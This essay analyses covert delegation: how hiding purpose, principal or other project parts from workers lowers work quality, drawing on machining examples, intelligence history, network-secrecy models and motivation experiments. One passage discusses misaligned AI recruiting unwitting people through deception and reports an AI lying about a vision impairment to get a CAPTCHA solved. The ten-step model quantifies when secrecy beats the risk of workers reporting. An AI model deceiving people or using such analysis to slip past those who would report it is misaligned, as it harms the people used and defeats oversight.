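# The tradeoff between secrecy and task specification in covert delegation

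## What covert delegation is and what a worker needs to know

Covert delegation means having other people do work while hiding from them what it is for, whom it serves, or both. Governments have used it to build weapons and run intelligence operations, and criminals use it to move stolen money. It is inherently difficult because skilled people rely on knowing what their work is for, usually without noticing.

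Suppose a customer sends a machine shop a drawing of a fist-sized steel housing and orders forty of them. The customer doesn't mention that the housings will go into small pumps that move seawater on boats.

The shop first has to buy metal. The customer has written only "stainless steel", which covers dozens of grades. One common grade, 303, cuts quickly and cleanly but resists salt poorly. Another, 316, is slower to machine but lasts much longer in seawater. A machinist who knows about the boats will buy 316 without having to ask. One who doesn't may well buy 303, and the parts will look perfect on delivery but corrode sooner in seawater.

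Tolerance, the permitted error in a dimension, also depends on how the part will be used. The hole through the middle of the housing is 25 mm across. If it has to grip a bearing, an error of a few hundredths of a millimetre ruins the fit. If a cable passes through it, a tenth of a millimetre either way does no harm, and working more precisely wastes the customer's money. The required surface finish depends on use too. A rubber seal that rubs against a rough surface soon leaks, but a face that touches nothing can stay as the cutter left it.

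The drawing also contains a mistake. Its side view shows four bolt holes stopping 12 mm into a wall 18 mm thick, but a table gives their depth as 21 mm, which would take them through the wall. A machinist who knows that the part belongs to a pump can see that somebody swapped two digits, because holes through the wall would let the water out. Without that knowledge, the machinist can't tell which depth is right, since the bolts might be meant to go through to nuts on the far side. The shop can call the customer, if there is one it can reach, or guess.

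American sales law addresses who is responsible for choices like these. Under the D.C. Code, which here follows a model code that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller implicitly promises that goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose only if the seller has reason to know that purpose and the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement. The official comment gives the example of shoes, which people generally buy to walk on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. A seller who doesn't know about the climbing breaks no promise by supplying walking shoes.

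A buyer can also work out every detail in advance. According to comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the promise of fitness does not normally arise when the buyer provides "precise and complete specifications", because the buyer is usually not relying on the seller. *Fit for What Purpose?* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls this building to print and notes that specifications can be detailed enough to "effectively swallow" any separate purpose the buyer had. The customer with the pumps could in principle keep the boats secret and still get good housings by specifying 316, the bearing fit, the seal finish and the right depth. But the customer would then have to know everything the machinist would have known. If the side view and the table had both read 21 mm, a shop working to print would have drilled forty leaking housings.

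### The terms

The *principal* is the person, organisation or AI system that wants the work done, in this case the customer. The *worker* is whoever carries out the task, paid or unpaid, skilled or unskilled. The whole shop can count as one worker. The *purpose* is what the finished work will be used for, in this case pumping seawater. The *specification* is everything the principal tells the worker about what to produce, to what standard and under what conditions. It includes the drawing, the order form and anything the customer adds on the phone.

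*Error-catching* means noticing that an instruction, a part or a result is wrong and speaking up or correcting it, as the informed machinist did with the swapped digits. *Checking ability* is the share of faulty work that the principal can recognise as faulty on delivery. A customer with a gauge can find an oversized hole in seconds, but the wrong grade of steel looks just like the right one, and a customer who cannot test for it will discover the mistake only when the part is in use at sea.

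A *cover story* is a false purpose that the principal gives to workers or outsiders. The customer would have used one if it had told the shop that the housings were for garden fountains. Intelligence agencies use the word "cover" more broadly. The glossary of the Church Committee, the US Senate committee that investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976, applies it to any guise that conceals people's true affiliation and the true sponsor of their activities. A *cutout* is a go-between who keeps the principal and the worker from knowing each other.

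*Compartmentalization* means dividing a project so that each worker learns only what the principal thinks that worker's own part requires. The US Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989) defines "compartmentation" almost identically. Compartmentalization follows the principle of *need-to-know*. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history of secrecy in the American atomic bomb programme, describes the wartime version, under which people received information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as the job required.

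Need-to-know can harm the work even though it promises each worker whatever the job requires, because someone other than the worker decides what that is. A customer who believes that machinists need only dimensions will, in good faith, withhold the one fact the machinist needed to choose the right steel.

### Three things to hide

Secrecy about a job can cover who the principal is, what the work is for, or what the other parts of the project are. Hiding each of these has a different drawback, though people tend to fail to distinguish them.

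Suppose the shop knows all about the seawater pump but deals with a broker who will not name the customer. The machinist still buys 316 and polishes the surface under the seal. But a question about the bolt holes has to go through the broker, who may not understand it, and the answer comes back late or garbled. No one at the shop can look up how the last batch for this customer turned out, either. Some of the CIA's companies hid the principal in this way. The Church Committee lists "proprietaries", ostensibly private firms able to do real business, which intelligence services set up and controlled to conceal the government's role. An employee of such a firm could fully understand the daily job.

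If the shop knows the customer's name but not what the order is for, it can call with questions, but the customer cannot answer freely, so the shop's choices of grade, finish and hole depth suffer. A cover story does a different kind of damage from silence. A machinist who has been told nothing knows that the choice of steel is a guess, while one who has been told the order is for garden fountains confidently buys the cheaper grade, because fresh water does it little harm. The Manhattan Project used both silence and cover stories. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of its workers did not know exactly what their own plant was making, and officials gave the staff of one plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. The principal's identity was hardly a secret there, since security officers appealed to the same workers' patriotism and their loyalty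 to the men at the front.

Finally, suppose the shop knows the customer and the pump but cannot see the drawing for the cover that bolts onto the housing, which another shop is making. One drawing puts the bolt holes on a 72 mm circle and the other on a 70 mm circle. Each shop follows its drawing exactly, but the parts do not fit together. Neither shop could have caught this, however skilled or well-meaning, so all the checking falls to the principal, who discovers the mismatch after forty of each part have been delivered. The Army accepted this risk on a large scale. It organised employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, broke up plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole, and barred suppliers from making and assembling an item at the same place.

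Hiding the rest of a project often hides its purpose too. When the bomb plants were ready to start up, their managers had orders to split purchases of raw materials among several suppliers so that none of them could easily tell what the materials were for.

### From witting to unwitting

A *witting* worker knows both the true purpose and the true principal, and a worker who doesn't know one or both is *unwitting*. Many unwitting workers still know or suspect part of the truth. In the Church Committee's glossary entry for "interview," for example, the person answering knows that he or she is giving information but often does not know the interviewer's true connection or purposes.

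The FBI has its own scale for money mules, people who pass funds along on someone else's behalf. *Money Mules*, a public warning from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes "unwitting" mules, who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Next come "witting" mules, who ignore warning signs or keep opening accounts after bank staff have cautioned them. At the top are "complicit" mules, who know their role in the scheme. The labels are a little confusing because only the complicit mules are fully aware of what they are doing. The FBI's "witting" group belongs in the middle, with those who suspect and prefer not to look.

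IC3 also notes that people in that middle group generally began as unwitting. Workers can become suspicious as the job goes on because the work itself gives them hints. This probably affects quality as well as secrecy. A worker who has begun to suspect something may refuse the job or report it, but may also stop asking questions, including useful ones about bolt holes.

Many customers leave out what a part is for because they forgot or never thought a machinist would care, not because they are hiding it. A careless order and a secretive one can look identical on paper, and the shop may make the same wrong part from either. If the machinist calls to ask, the careless customer says the part is for a boat and the problem is solved, but the secretive one has to refuse, deflect or lie. Careless customers also omit facts more or less at random, whereas secretive ones omit those that point to the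 use, which are often the facts the worker most needs. Evidence about badly briefed workers is therefore only partial evidence about deceived ones.

### The tradeoff

The information a worker needs to do a job well often also lets them guess its purpose. If a customer asks for 316 stainless, a bearing fit, a polished surface for a seal and walls that hold water under pressure, an experienced machinist will think of a pump, and probably of salt water. But some details, such as the corrected depth of a bolt hole, reveal very little, and some jobs need no information that hints at the purpose.

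A British case closely followed the machine-shop pattern. In the late 1980s Iraq was trying to build a huge long-range gun, known as Project Babylon, designed by the engineer Gerald Bull. Bull's company, Space Research Corporation, went to British metal firms for tubes. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* prints extracts from Sir Richard Scott's official inquiry, including a Security Service note of July 1988. According to the note, Bull's company had asked a firm for two 605 mm steel tubes, one 6 metres long and the other 12. The firm became suspicious, partly because the company did not explain who the customer was or what the tubes were for, and it told defence intelligence staff. Bill Weir, a Ministry of Defence scientist, then worked out the likely uses from the specifications alone: pressure vessels, the nuclear industry (which he thought unlikely) and gun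 barrels. Scott drew conclusions from the note only on the condition that what it recorded was true.

If it was, then the silence about the purpose aroused suspicion, and the dimensions, which the company had to give to get usable tubes, left only a few possible purposes. Another order came with a cover story. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told the House of Commons that Sheffield Forgemasters had asked in July 1988 about exporting tubes to Iraq for the polymerisation of polyethylene. Ridley understood this method of making plastic to take place under very high pressure, so the cover story was at least consistent with the tubes. The specifications still caused trouble. A written answer in Hansard (1990) from that December says that a member of Parliament acting for the forging firm Walter Somers once approached the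 trade department because of a change in the specification.

Guessing the purpose did not stop the project, because a worker who sees through a secret order endangers the principal only if someone acts on the worker's report. Officials decided in 1988 that the tubes needed no export licence. Customs officers seized the last eight only in April 1990, by which time 44 had already gone to Iraq, according to opposition members of Parliament. Scott found that officials had kept no proper record of the warnings from Walter Somers and had failed to pass on what they knew.

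The same tradeoff comes up in arguments about *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In some accounts of an AI catastrophe, such a system lacks some skill or physical reach and makes up for it by using people who do not know what they are helping. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI systems could "recruit human allies through persuasion or deception", and allows that the physical world might slow down systems able to act only through computers. It opens with a 2023 incident in which an AI system claimed to have a vision impairment to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The lie did not make the work worse, because a person can solve a CAPTCHA without knowing what it is for, but it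 would be harder to order a pump housing from a stranger in this way.

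## Why hiding the purpose should lower quality, and when it should not

Few skilled jobs are as self-contained as solving a CAPTCHA. Not knowing the purpose can harm most skilled work in at least five ways, though not every job suffers from all five. The orders for pump housings illustrated four: gaps in the instructions, a false purpose, a mistake the shop could not resolve, and parts that did not fit. The fifth is a loss of effort.

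A second invented example shows what makes the damage greater or smaller. The directors of a company with 400 employees are planning to move its head office to another American city, and they don't want the staff to know until the decision is final. They ask a finance analyst to collect figures on office rents in six cities.

### Five kinds of damage

The analyst has to decide what sort of office to look at, in which districts and from what date, and will choose whatever is usual unless given a reason not to. That might be the average rent for all offices in the city centre, which lumps together suites for five people and whole buildings. The directors need room for 400 under one roof in about two years' time, which is a different market. The finished table will look fine and its figures will be accurate, but they will describe the wrong market. The harm depends on how far the usual choice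 is from the right one, so a vague order does less damage when the purpose is ordinary, but covert projects often have unusual purposes.

Suppose the directors expect questions, so they tell the analyst they want to know whether the company is overpaying for its present building. Good work now means picking older buildings like the present one and leaving out towers still under construction, which make a poor comparison. But those towers may be the best candidates for a company that wants to move in two years. Skill makes the result worse, because a good analyst removes the towers, while a lazy one might have sent a long, unsorted list that included them. A cover story does little damage if the false purpose calls for the same work as the true one. If the directors had said they might open a large second office, the figures would have been nearly right, but the staff might soon have been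 talking about a move.

The list of cities also says "Portland, ME" (Maine) when the directors meant Portland, Oregon. An analyst who knew that the company wanted to be near its customers on the Pacific coast would notice the mistake at once. An analyst who doesn't know the purpose has no more reason to doubt Maine than any other place on the list, whereas the machinist who was given two different depths for the bolt holes had a contradiction to ask about. The directors could safely have answered a question about Portland, but nobody thinks to ask. Workers in a secretive organisation, where many instructions look odd and managers discourage questions, may also learn to follow odd instructions without comment, including mistaken ones.

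Meanwhile the directors have asked someone in the personnel department to estimate commuting times in the same cities. Neither employee knows about the other. The analyst stops at the city limits, while the colleague measures journeys to business parks across the metropolitan area, so the two tables don't fit together. In an open project the two employees would have agreed on the boundary. This problem grows quickly with the number of parts. Two parts make only one pair that has to match, but ten parts make 45 pairs if every part touches every other.

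Finally, hiding the purpose can reduce effort. People tend to work harder at things that seem to matter, and a worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't easily tell whether it matters. The analyst takes the request for a routine one and gives it an afternoon. But a principal can raise effort in other ways, such as pay, and knowing the purpose can also lower it. An analyst who would have to sell a house and change the children's school might do a worse job after hearing about the move. Of the five kinds of damage, I expect this one to vary most from worker to worker, and experimenters have measured some of it directly.

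### Building a part without knowing the rest

The directors could have made the two tables fit by fixing the boundary of each city in advance, without telling either employee about the other or about the move. Software engineers rely on the same idea. Parnas (1972) went further in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, arguing that programmers do better work when they know less about one another's parts.

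His example was a program that makes a KWIC (key word in context) index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes extra versions of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Call of the Wild" also becomes "Wild Call of the". It then sorts all the versions alphabetically so that a reader who remembers one word of a title can find it.

The conventional design for this program gives each step its own module. One module reads the lines in, another makes the shifted versions, another sorts them, and another prints them, with a small one to run the rest in order. All of them work directly on the same stored text, so every programmer has to know how the computer stores it, down to the packing of four characters into each unit of memory. The teams have to design these formats together. If anyone later changes the packing, every module has to change.

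In the alternative design, only one module contains the details of how the computer stores the text. When another module needs the third character of the second word in line 40, it uses a fixed command that returns the character. Changing the storage method then affects only one module. The finished programs could be identical, because the two designs differ only in how they divide the work and the knowledge. Parnas called his criterion "information hiding". He expected teams using it to start work on their separate modules much sooner, and he thought each module would be easier to understand alone, though he described this as a "subjective judgment". His evidence was modest. Undergraduates had used the design successfully in a class project, and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

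The principle works because the parts fit together through a complete *interface* for each module, which states in advance everything the rest of the program will request from the module and what it must return. The programmer of the storage module still has choices to make, but none of them affects anyone else, so the interface leaves no gaps that the programmer could fill wrongly, and a cover story would serve no purpose.

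An interface, like a drawing, can contain a mistake. Parnas later found one in his own design. His specification for the module that shifts the words required the shifted lines to come in a particular order, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines already in alphabetical order, which would have left the sorting module with nothing to do. Only someone who knew the whole program could see that the requirement was unnecessary.

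With this kind of hiding, the programmer of the storage module doesn't know how the other modules work inside but does know exactly what they need from it. A covert principal often wants to hide those requirements too. So the principle works well for hiding the rest of a project, but it works for hiding the purpose only when a complete interface doesn't reveal it. The directors could ask for the rent on at least 6,000 square metres in one building, available in two years, anywhere in the metropolitan area. They would get the right figures, but the analyst would probably guess why they wanted them. A request for a sorting routine reveals much less, since thousands of different programs need to sort things.

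Someone who understands the whole job must write the interfaces before work starts, as with building to print. In a covert project, only the principal or a helper who knows the purpose can do this.

### A ten-step project

Secrecy can be worth the loss of quality if openness would end the project. In an invented example, a project has ten steps, each carried out by a different worker, and it fails if any step is faulty or if any worker reports it to someone who can stop it. A worker who knows the purpose does the step properly with probability 0.9 and reports the project with probability 0.2. A worker who does not know the purpose does the step properly with probability 0.75 and reports the project with probability 0.002. Faults and reports are independent of each other and across workers.

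With informed workers, each step has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 probability of being both sound and unreported, so the probability for all ten steps is 0.72 to the tenth power, or about 0.04. With uninformed workers, the probability is 0.75 × 0.998 = 0.7485 for each step and about 0.055 for all ten. Both principals will almost certainly fail, but for different reasons. Informed workers would get all ten steps right about 35% of the time, but there is only an 11% chance that none of them reports. Uninformed workers almost certainly won't report, because they don't know the purpose, but they will almost certainly get at least one step wrong.

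Suppose the principal inspects each step on delivery, spots 80% of the faulty ones and reorders each of those once from a new worker who knows as much as the first. An uninformed worker delivers a faulty step without reporting anything with probability 0.2495. Inspection and replacement fix such a step with probability 0.8 × 0.7485, which adds 0.149 to the chance of success for each step and raises it from 0.7485 to about 0.898. The chance of finishing all ten steps rises to 0.34, six times as high as before. The same inspection raises the informed project's chance only to 0.07, because it can't undo a report and each informed replacement is another person who might make one.

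The result reverses if the informed workers don't mind what they are helping with. If only 2% of them would report the project, telling them gives a 0.28 chance of success even without any inspection, compared with 0.055 for keeping them ignorant. The table shows the chance of finishing the project without being reported at four levels of checking ability.

| Faulty steps the principal spots | Informed workers, 20% report | Uninformed workers, 0.2% report | Informed workers, 2% report |
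|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.070 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.081 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

With these numbers and no inspection, secrecy works better than openness if more than about 17% of informed workers would report. If the principal can spot 80% of faults, the threshold drops to about 7%. Secrecy therefore helps when workers would object, and how much it helps depends mostly on how well the principal can check the work.

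Whether workers would report depends on their circumstances as well as their consciences. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when a member who leaves and exposes it would lose little and gain a lot. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* takes up his idea and gives the example of Edward Snowden, who revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013 even though he stood to lose a lot. A worker who has no one to tell, or who has much to lose by telling, belongs in the 2% column even if the purpose is appalling.

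Some of the assumptions make secrecy look better than it is. The 80% catch rate applies to all faults, but mistakes that come from ignorance often look fine on delivery, like the accurate table of the wrong rents. A principal who catches 80% of careless slips might catch only half of these, which lowers the chance of success from 0.34 to 0.18. The reporting rate of 0.002 also assumes that uninformed workers stay uninformed. If the principal adds enough detail to raise a worker's success from 0.75 to 0.85, some workers may guess the purpose from it. Without inspection, the extra detail stops being worthwhile when about 12% of workers guess and report.

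Assuming that workers' faults are independent probably makes the project look harder than it would be. If faults tend to occur together, for example because all ten steps rest on the same false story, the chance that all ten are sound is higher than 0.75 to the tenth power. If the story ruins either every step or none, the chance is 0.75.

### Secrecy in the shape of a network

Mathematicians and economists have built more formal models of secrecy in organisations. These models describe who is in touch with whom, or who could expose whom, but have no variable for how well anyone understands the task. They therefore cover a different part of the problem from the ten-step example.

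In the best-known study, *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) asked which pattern of contacts gives a secret group the best balance between staying hidden and coordinating. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019) set out the definitions in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*. Each member is a point, and a line joins two members who communicate directly. The distance between two members is the smallest number of lines a message must travel along to get from one to the other.

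*Information* is the inverse of the average distance between members. It equals 1 if everyone can talk directly, and falls as messages pass through more people. *Secrecy* is the average share of the group that remains unexposed when the authorities catch one member. In the simplest version, they are equally likely to catch anyone, and then find all of that person's direct contacts. In a group of *n* people, catching someone with *d* contacts leaves a share of (*n* − *d* − 1)/*n* unexposed. A network's score is its information multiplied by its secrecy, so a zero on either measure makes the whole score zero. This is the *Nash bargaining* rule from game theory, which treats the two aims as if they were two parties dividing a gain.

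In a star of five people, the person in the centre is in contact with the other four, who have no contact with each other. Of the ten pairs, four are at distance 1 and six at distance 2, for a total distance of 16. Information is the number of pairs divided by this total, 10/16 or 0.625. If the authorities catch the central person, they find everyone. If they catch one of the others, they find that person and the centre, and three of the five remain hidden. The average share that remains hidden is 0.48, and 0.625 × 0.48 gives a score of 0.30. Scores for the other shapes are calculated in the same way.

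| Five people arranged as | Information | Secrecy | Score | Score if well-connected members are likelier to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ring | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Line | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Complete network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, each person's chance of being the one caught is proportional to their number of contacts plus one, instead of being equal for everyone. In the star, the central person's chance rises from 1/5 to 5/13, and since that person's arrest exposes everybody, the star loses its lead. The ring's score stays the same because everyone in it has exactly two contacts. For larger groups under this assumption, Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best shapes were a ring with some extra links or a wheel, which is a ring around a central member.

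The results also depend on how often the authorities discover a contact after an arrest. The table covers the case where they always do. If they rarely do, contacts add little risk, and the complete network, which scores zero in the table, becomes the best. For five people who are equally likely to be caught first, this happens when the chance of discovering each contact falls below one half.

*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) poses the problem differently and also arrives at rings. A leader designs a network and hides in it, and an opponent then attacks one member to catch the leader and break up the group. The best design joins the connected members either in a ring or in a core with other members around it. If a ring loses any one member, the rest can still reach one another.

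Researchers disagree about how secrecy affects real groups, as might be expected when so much depends on the assumptions. Everton and Cunningham describe one camp that holds that a strong need for secrecy makes networks sparse and decentralised, and another that holds that it makes them dense and centralised, partly because long chains of messages are risky and partly because close ties keep members loyal. Criminal networks reconstructed from court records and wiretaps offer some evidence on this question.

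These models assume that a link carries every message perfectly, whatever it says, which is a problem when applying them to covert delegation. The person at the centre of a star could pass along two drawings that don't match, and the score would still be 0.30. Putting a cutout between a customer and a machine shop increases the distance between them from 1 to 2, which lowers the information measure a little. But the measure is the same whether the cutout understands the question about the bolt holes or garbles it.

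### Information as a hold over people

Members of a criminal group can also use what they know about each other to keep each other in line. Courts don't enforce agreements between criminals, so the members need another reason to do their share. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a group in which each member has a compromising fact about himself, such as his identity or whereabouts, and can reveal it to someone else. Whoever knows the fact can punish him if he shirks. The paper cites the case of a journalist reporting on organised crime who had to divulge his address and his close family's.

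Revealing the fact is also dangerous, because if the authorities catch the person who knows it, they also catch the person it is about. The group therefore has to balance cooperation against vulnerability. In the full model, members repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating benefits the whole group, but the member who cooperates gives up more than he gets back from his own contribution, so without some threat everyone would prefer to leave the work to the others.

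In a simplified case with four people, each member who reveals his fact to someone brings the group a benefit of 1, and each member caught is a loss of 2. The authorities catch A and B directly with probability 1/4 each. If A reveals his fact to B, the authorities can also catch A through B. This adds to the danger only when they catch B directly but miss A, which happens with probability 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The expected loss is therefore 2 × 3/16, or 3/8. This is well below the benefit of 1, so A and B should exchange facts.

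C and D both run the same higher risk. If they pair up with each other, each falls whenever the authorities catch the other. If they instead reveal their facts to A or B, they fall whenever the authorities catch either of those two, which happens with probability 7/16. So the two pairs should stay separate as long as the risk to C and D is no more than 7/16, and above that C and D should reveal their facts to A or B. In general, when all members run about the same risk, the best structure is either separate pairs or no sharing at all. When their risks differ enough, the best structure is a hierarchy in which the one or two least exposed people hold information about the most exposed. The authorities can sometimes push a group out of pairs and into a less efficient hierarchy by leaving one member alone and watching the rest equally.

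Baccara and Bar-Isaac also considered authorities who look for criminal activity instead of watching particular people. In that case, a boss who takes no part in the daily business runs no risk of direct detection and can safely hold information about everyone. In their four-person example, they value such a hierarchy at 3 and two separate pairs at only 1/2. The comparison is lopsided because it counts the risk that active members run through their own activity only for the pairs. Counting it for the hierarchy too lowers the hierarchy's value to 1.5, which is still higher than that of the pairs.

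This model addresses only one of the five kinds of damage that secrecy does, the loss of effort. It suggests that strangers hired through a cutout might put in less effort because nobody in the project has much leverage over them. In the model, members of the group either cooperate or don't, and those who cooperate never make the wrong part by mistake.

### How many people can know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify how the number of people who know a secret affects how long it lasts, mainly to show that huge scientific hoaxes such as a faked moon landing could not have stayed hidden. In his model, each person who knows has the same small probability *p* of leaking the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak exposes it. If *N* people know, the yearly rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the probability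 that the secret is out after *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

He estimated *p* from three real secrets, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did. For the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives about four leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same rate. A scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI gave a rate about 60 times as high. At the lowest rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members if the secret has to last five years, and 125 if it has to last a century. At the FBI rate, the limit for five years is 42.

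Critics soon found that Grimes's formula mishandled groups that shrink over time, as Little Atoms explained. For a group that falls from 5,000 to 2,500 members in ten years, his curve showed the risk for a group that had always had 2,500. Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, and Grimes later used it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The limits of 2,500, 125 and 42 did not change, because they assume a group of constant size.

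The inputs are a more serious problem. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called them "completely unsupportable". All three secrets in the sample had come out, and leaving out secrets that held pushes the estimated leak rate up. The headcounts push it down, because Grimes included the whole staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. He acknowledged both problems and thought the inflated headcounts had the larger effect, but nobody knows how many secrets have never come out. The formula also caps the yearly rate at 1, so even a secret shared by a billion people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

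The model helps explain why principals hide a project's purpose from workers. Only people with adequate knowledge of the deception count towards *N*. With the lowest leak rate, a secret known to 30,000 people has a 44% chance of coming out within five years. If the same 30,000 people work on the project but only 50 of them know what it is for, the chance is about 0.1%. That calculation treats the other 29,950 as unable to guess the purpose, and it leaves out the mistakes they make.

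## Experiments on workers who are told less

The mistakes that uninformed people make are easier to measure than leaks, because an experimenter can give two groups the same job, tell one group less and compare the results. Researchers have run such experiments with crowd workers, fundraisers and students, but mostly to learn about motivation or training, so they seldom withheld anything secret. Each experiment bears on only one or two of the five ways secrecy can damage work.

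### Purpose and effort

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the loss of effort almost in isolation. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that it was helping researchers identify tumour cells, and thanked them. They told another group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave the rest the same instructions as the second group, but warned them that nobody would keep their labels. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents and each later one paid a cent less, down to 2 cents, so people had to decide when to stop.

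Every worker watched the same explanation of how to mark a cell and had to pass a quiz before starting, so knowing the purpose couldn't fill any gaps in the specification. The workers' labels also didn't have to fit together.

| | Told it was for cancer research | Told nothing | Told the labels would be thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
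| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

People who were told the work was for cancer research mainly did more of it. The share who labelled at least five images was nearly a quarter higher than among people told no purpose. Counting everyone hired, even those who quit before finishing one image, people told about cancer research labelled about 5.7 images each on average, compared with 4.7 for those told no purpose. A principal who wanted to keep the purpose secret could have got the same number of labels by hiring 23% more people.

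Accuracy hardly changed. The table shows a gap of 2.5 percentage points, but it weights every worker equally, whether they labelled one image or fifty. When Chandler and Kapelner weighted every image equally instead, the gap fell to 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. One likely reason is that labels made after a worker's tenth image were about 14 points less accurate, and the people who had heard about cancer research made more of those later labels. The comparison also leaves out everyone who quit before finishing an image. More people quit when they knew less, so if the quitters would have been careless, the true loss of accuracy is somewhat larger.

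Workers who expected their labels to be discarded labeled about as many images as workers who were given no purpose, but their accuracy was 7 points lower. A principal who presents a job as a practice run might therefore get careless work, which is harder to fix than a shortage of labels. But the workers may have assumed that nobody would check their labels, and a principal who gives a false purpose can still check them.

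The story about cancer research was a cover story. The images were ten doctored look-alikes, and the labels went to two researchers studying motivation, so even the workers who thought they knew the purpose were unwitting. The false purpose raised output and did no visible harm, presumably because it required the same work as the true one. Some workers in the other groups still connected the task to medicine. One who had been told no purpose assumed that the objects were cells, and another suggested using crowd workers for similar jobs in pathology.

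Fundraisers responded much more strongly, but they were given more than information. Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2006) had some callers at a fundraising organisation meet someone who had benefited from the money. A month later, these callers were spending 142% more time on the phone than before and raising 171% more money. They raised only about 12% more per minute, so most of the gain came from longer calling. Callers who read a letter from the same person and discussed it among themselves did not improve significantly, and neither did callers with no exposure to him.

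In Grant's later work, reading about the people they helped was enough to improve fundraising callers' performance. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports three field experiments with callers and lifeguards. *Is purpose really an effective motivator?*, a post on the writer Daniel Pink's website, describes the first. Some callers read stories by people whose scholarships the organisation had paid for, others read colleagues' accounts of how the job had benefited them, and the rest read nothing. Callers who read about the scholarships improved on their earlier performance and did better than both other groups.

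It isn't clear why stories worked where a letter had failed. The callers in both studies presumably knew roughly what they were raising money for, and the experiments made that purpose more vivid. The results therefore can't show how hard people work when they have no idea what the work is for. The letter's failure suggests that a principal who withholds a bare statement of purpose may reduce workers' effort only a little, at least if they already have a reason to do the job.

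### Steps without an explanation

Working harder doesn't help a worker who is doing the wrong thing. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, studied people who could follow instructions but didn't know why they worked. The study is relevant to how secrecy can leave gaps in the specification and keep workers from catching mistakes.

Forty people learned to operate a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and some indicator lights. They learned ten procedures for making one particular light flash, two for normal operation and eight for when a part had failed. Half first studied a diagram and description of the device's insides. In this description, power flowed from the switch through a booster to two storage units, and the knob selected which unit supplied a weapon on the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. The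 other half learned the same procedures by rote.

People who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 28% less time and later performed correctly in 80% of trials, compared with 67% for the rote learners. At those rates, a project that depended on ten such steps would have an 11% chance of being done entirely correctly by someone who had studied the diagram, and less than a 2% chance with a rote learner. However, the explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training. A principal who needs a job done only once may therefore be better off giving rote instructions, even when there is nothing to hide.

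The experimenters deliberately put unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. People could see from the lights, as soon as the power was on, that the usual method would fail, but the instructions still included it. A week after training, people who knew how the device worked skipped the useless steps 48% of the time when they could, compared with 16% for rote learners. This is about as close as the experiment comes to the machinist who spots swapped digits on a drawing, although the flaw here only wasted time.

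When the experimenters encouraged everyone to use their own judgement by looking for shortcuts, the rote learners' share of correct trials fell from 70% to 60%, while the others' stayed at about 81%. A covert principal who can't explain a job therefore can't rely on telling workers to use their common sense, because common sense depends on knowing what the job is.

Understanding the device also led to some mistakes. People who had studied the diagram made 174 errors, compared with the rote learners' 300. But in about 49 of those 174, they gave up without pressing the button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. The rote learners did this only about 15 times. Almost everyone mishandled one fault, in which the lights showed that the storage unit was fine and the weapon itself had failed. Most people in both groups went on to try the other storage unit.

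The explanation in this experiment covered both what the device was for and how its parts connected, which a covert principal would want to separate. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested the two separately. Thirty students had to work out for themselves how to make the light flash. Some read about the weapon and the invented physics behind it but learned nothing about the controls. Others learned which control connected to which part, with neutral names such as "pulser" in place of "phaser bank". The rest learned both or neither. The table gives the average number of switch settings and button presses the students tried before they finished.

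| | Not told what the device was for | Told what it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls connected | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told how the controls connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Students who knew the connections did equally well whether or not they knew what the device was for. Among those who didn't know the connections, hearing about the weapon seemed to help a little, but each of these groups had only five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

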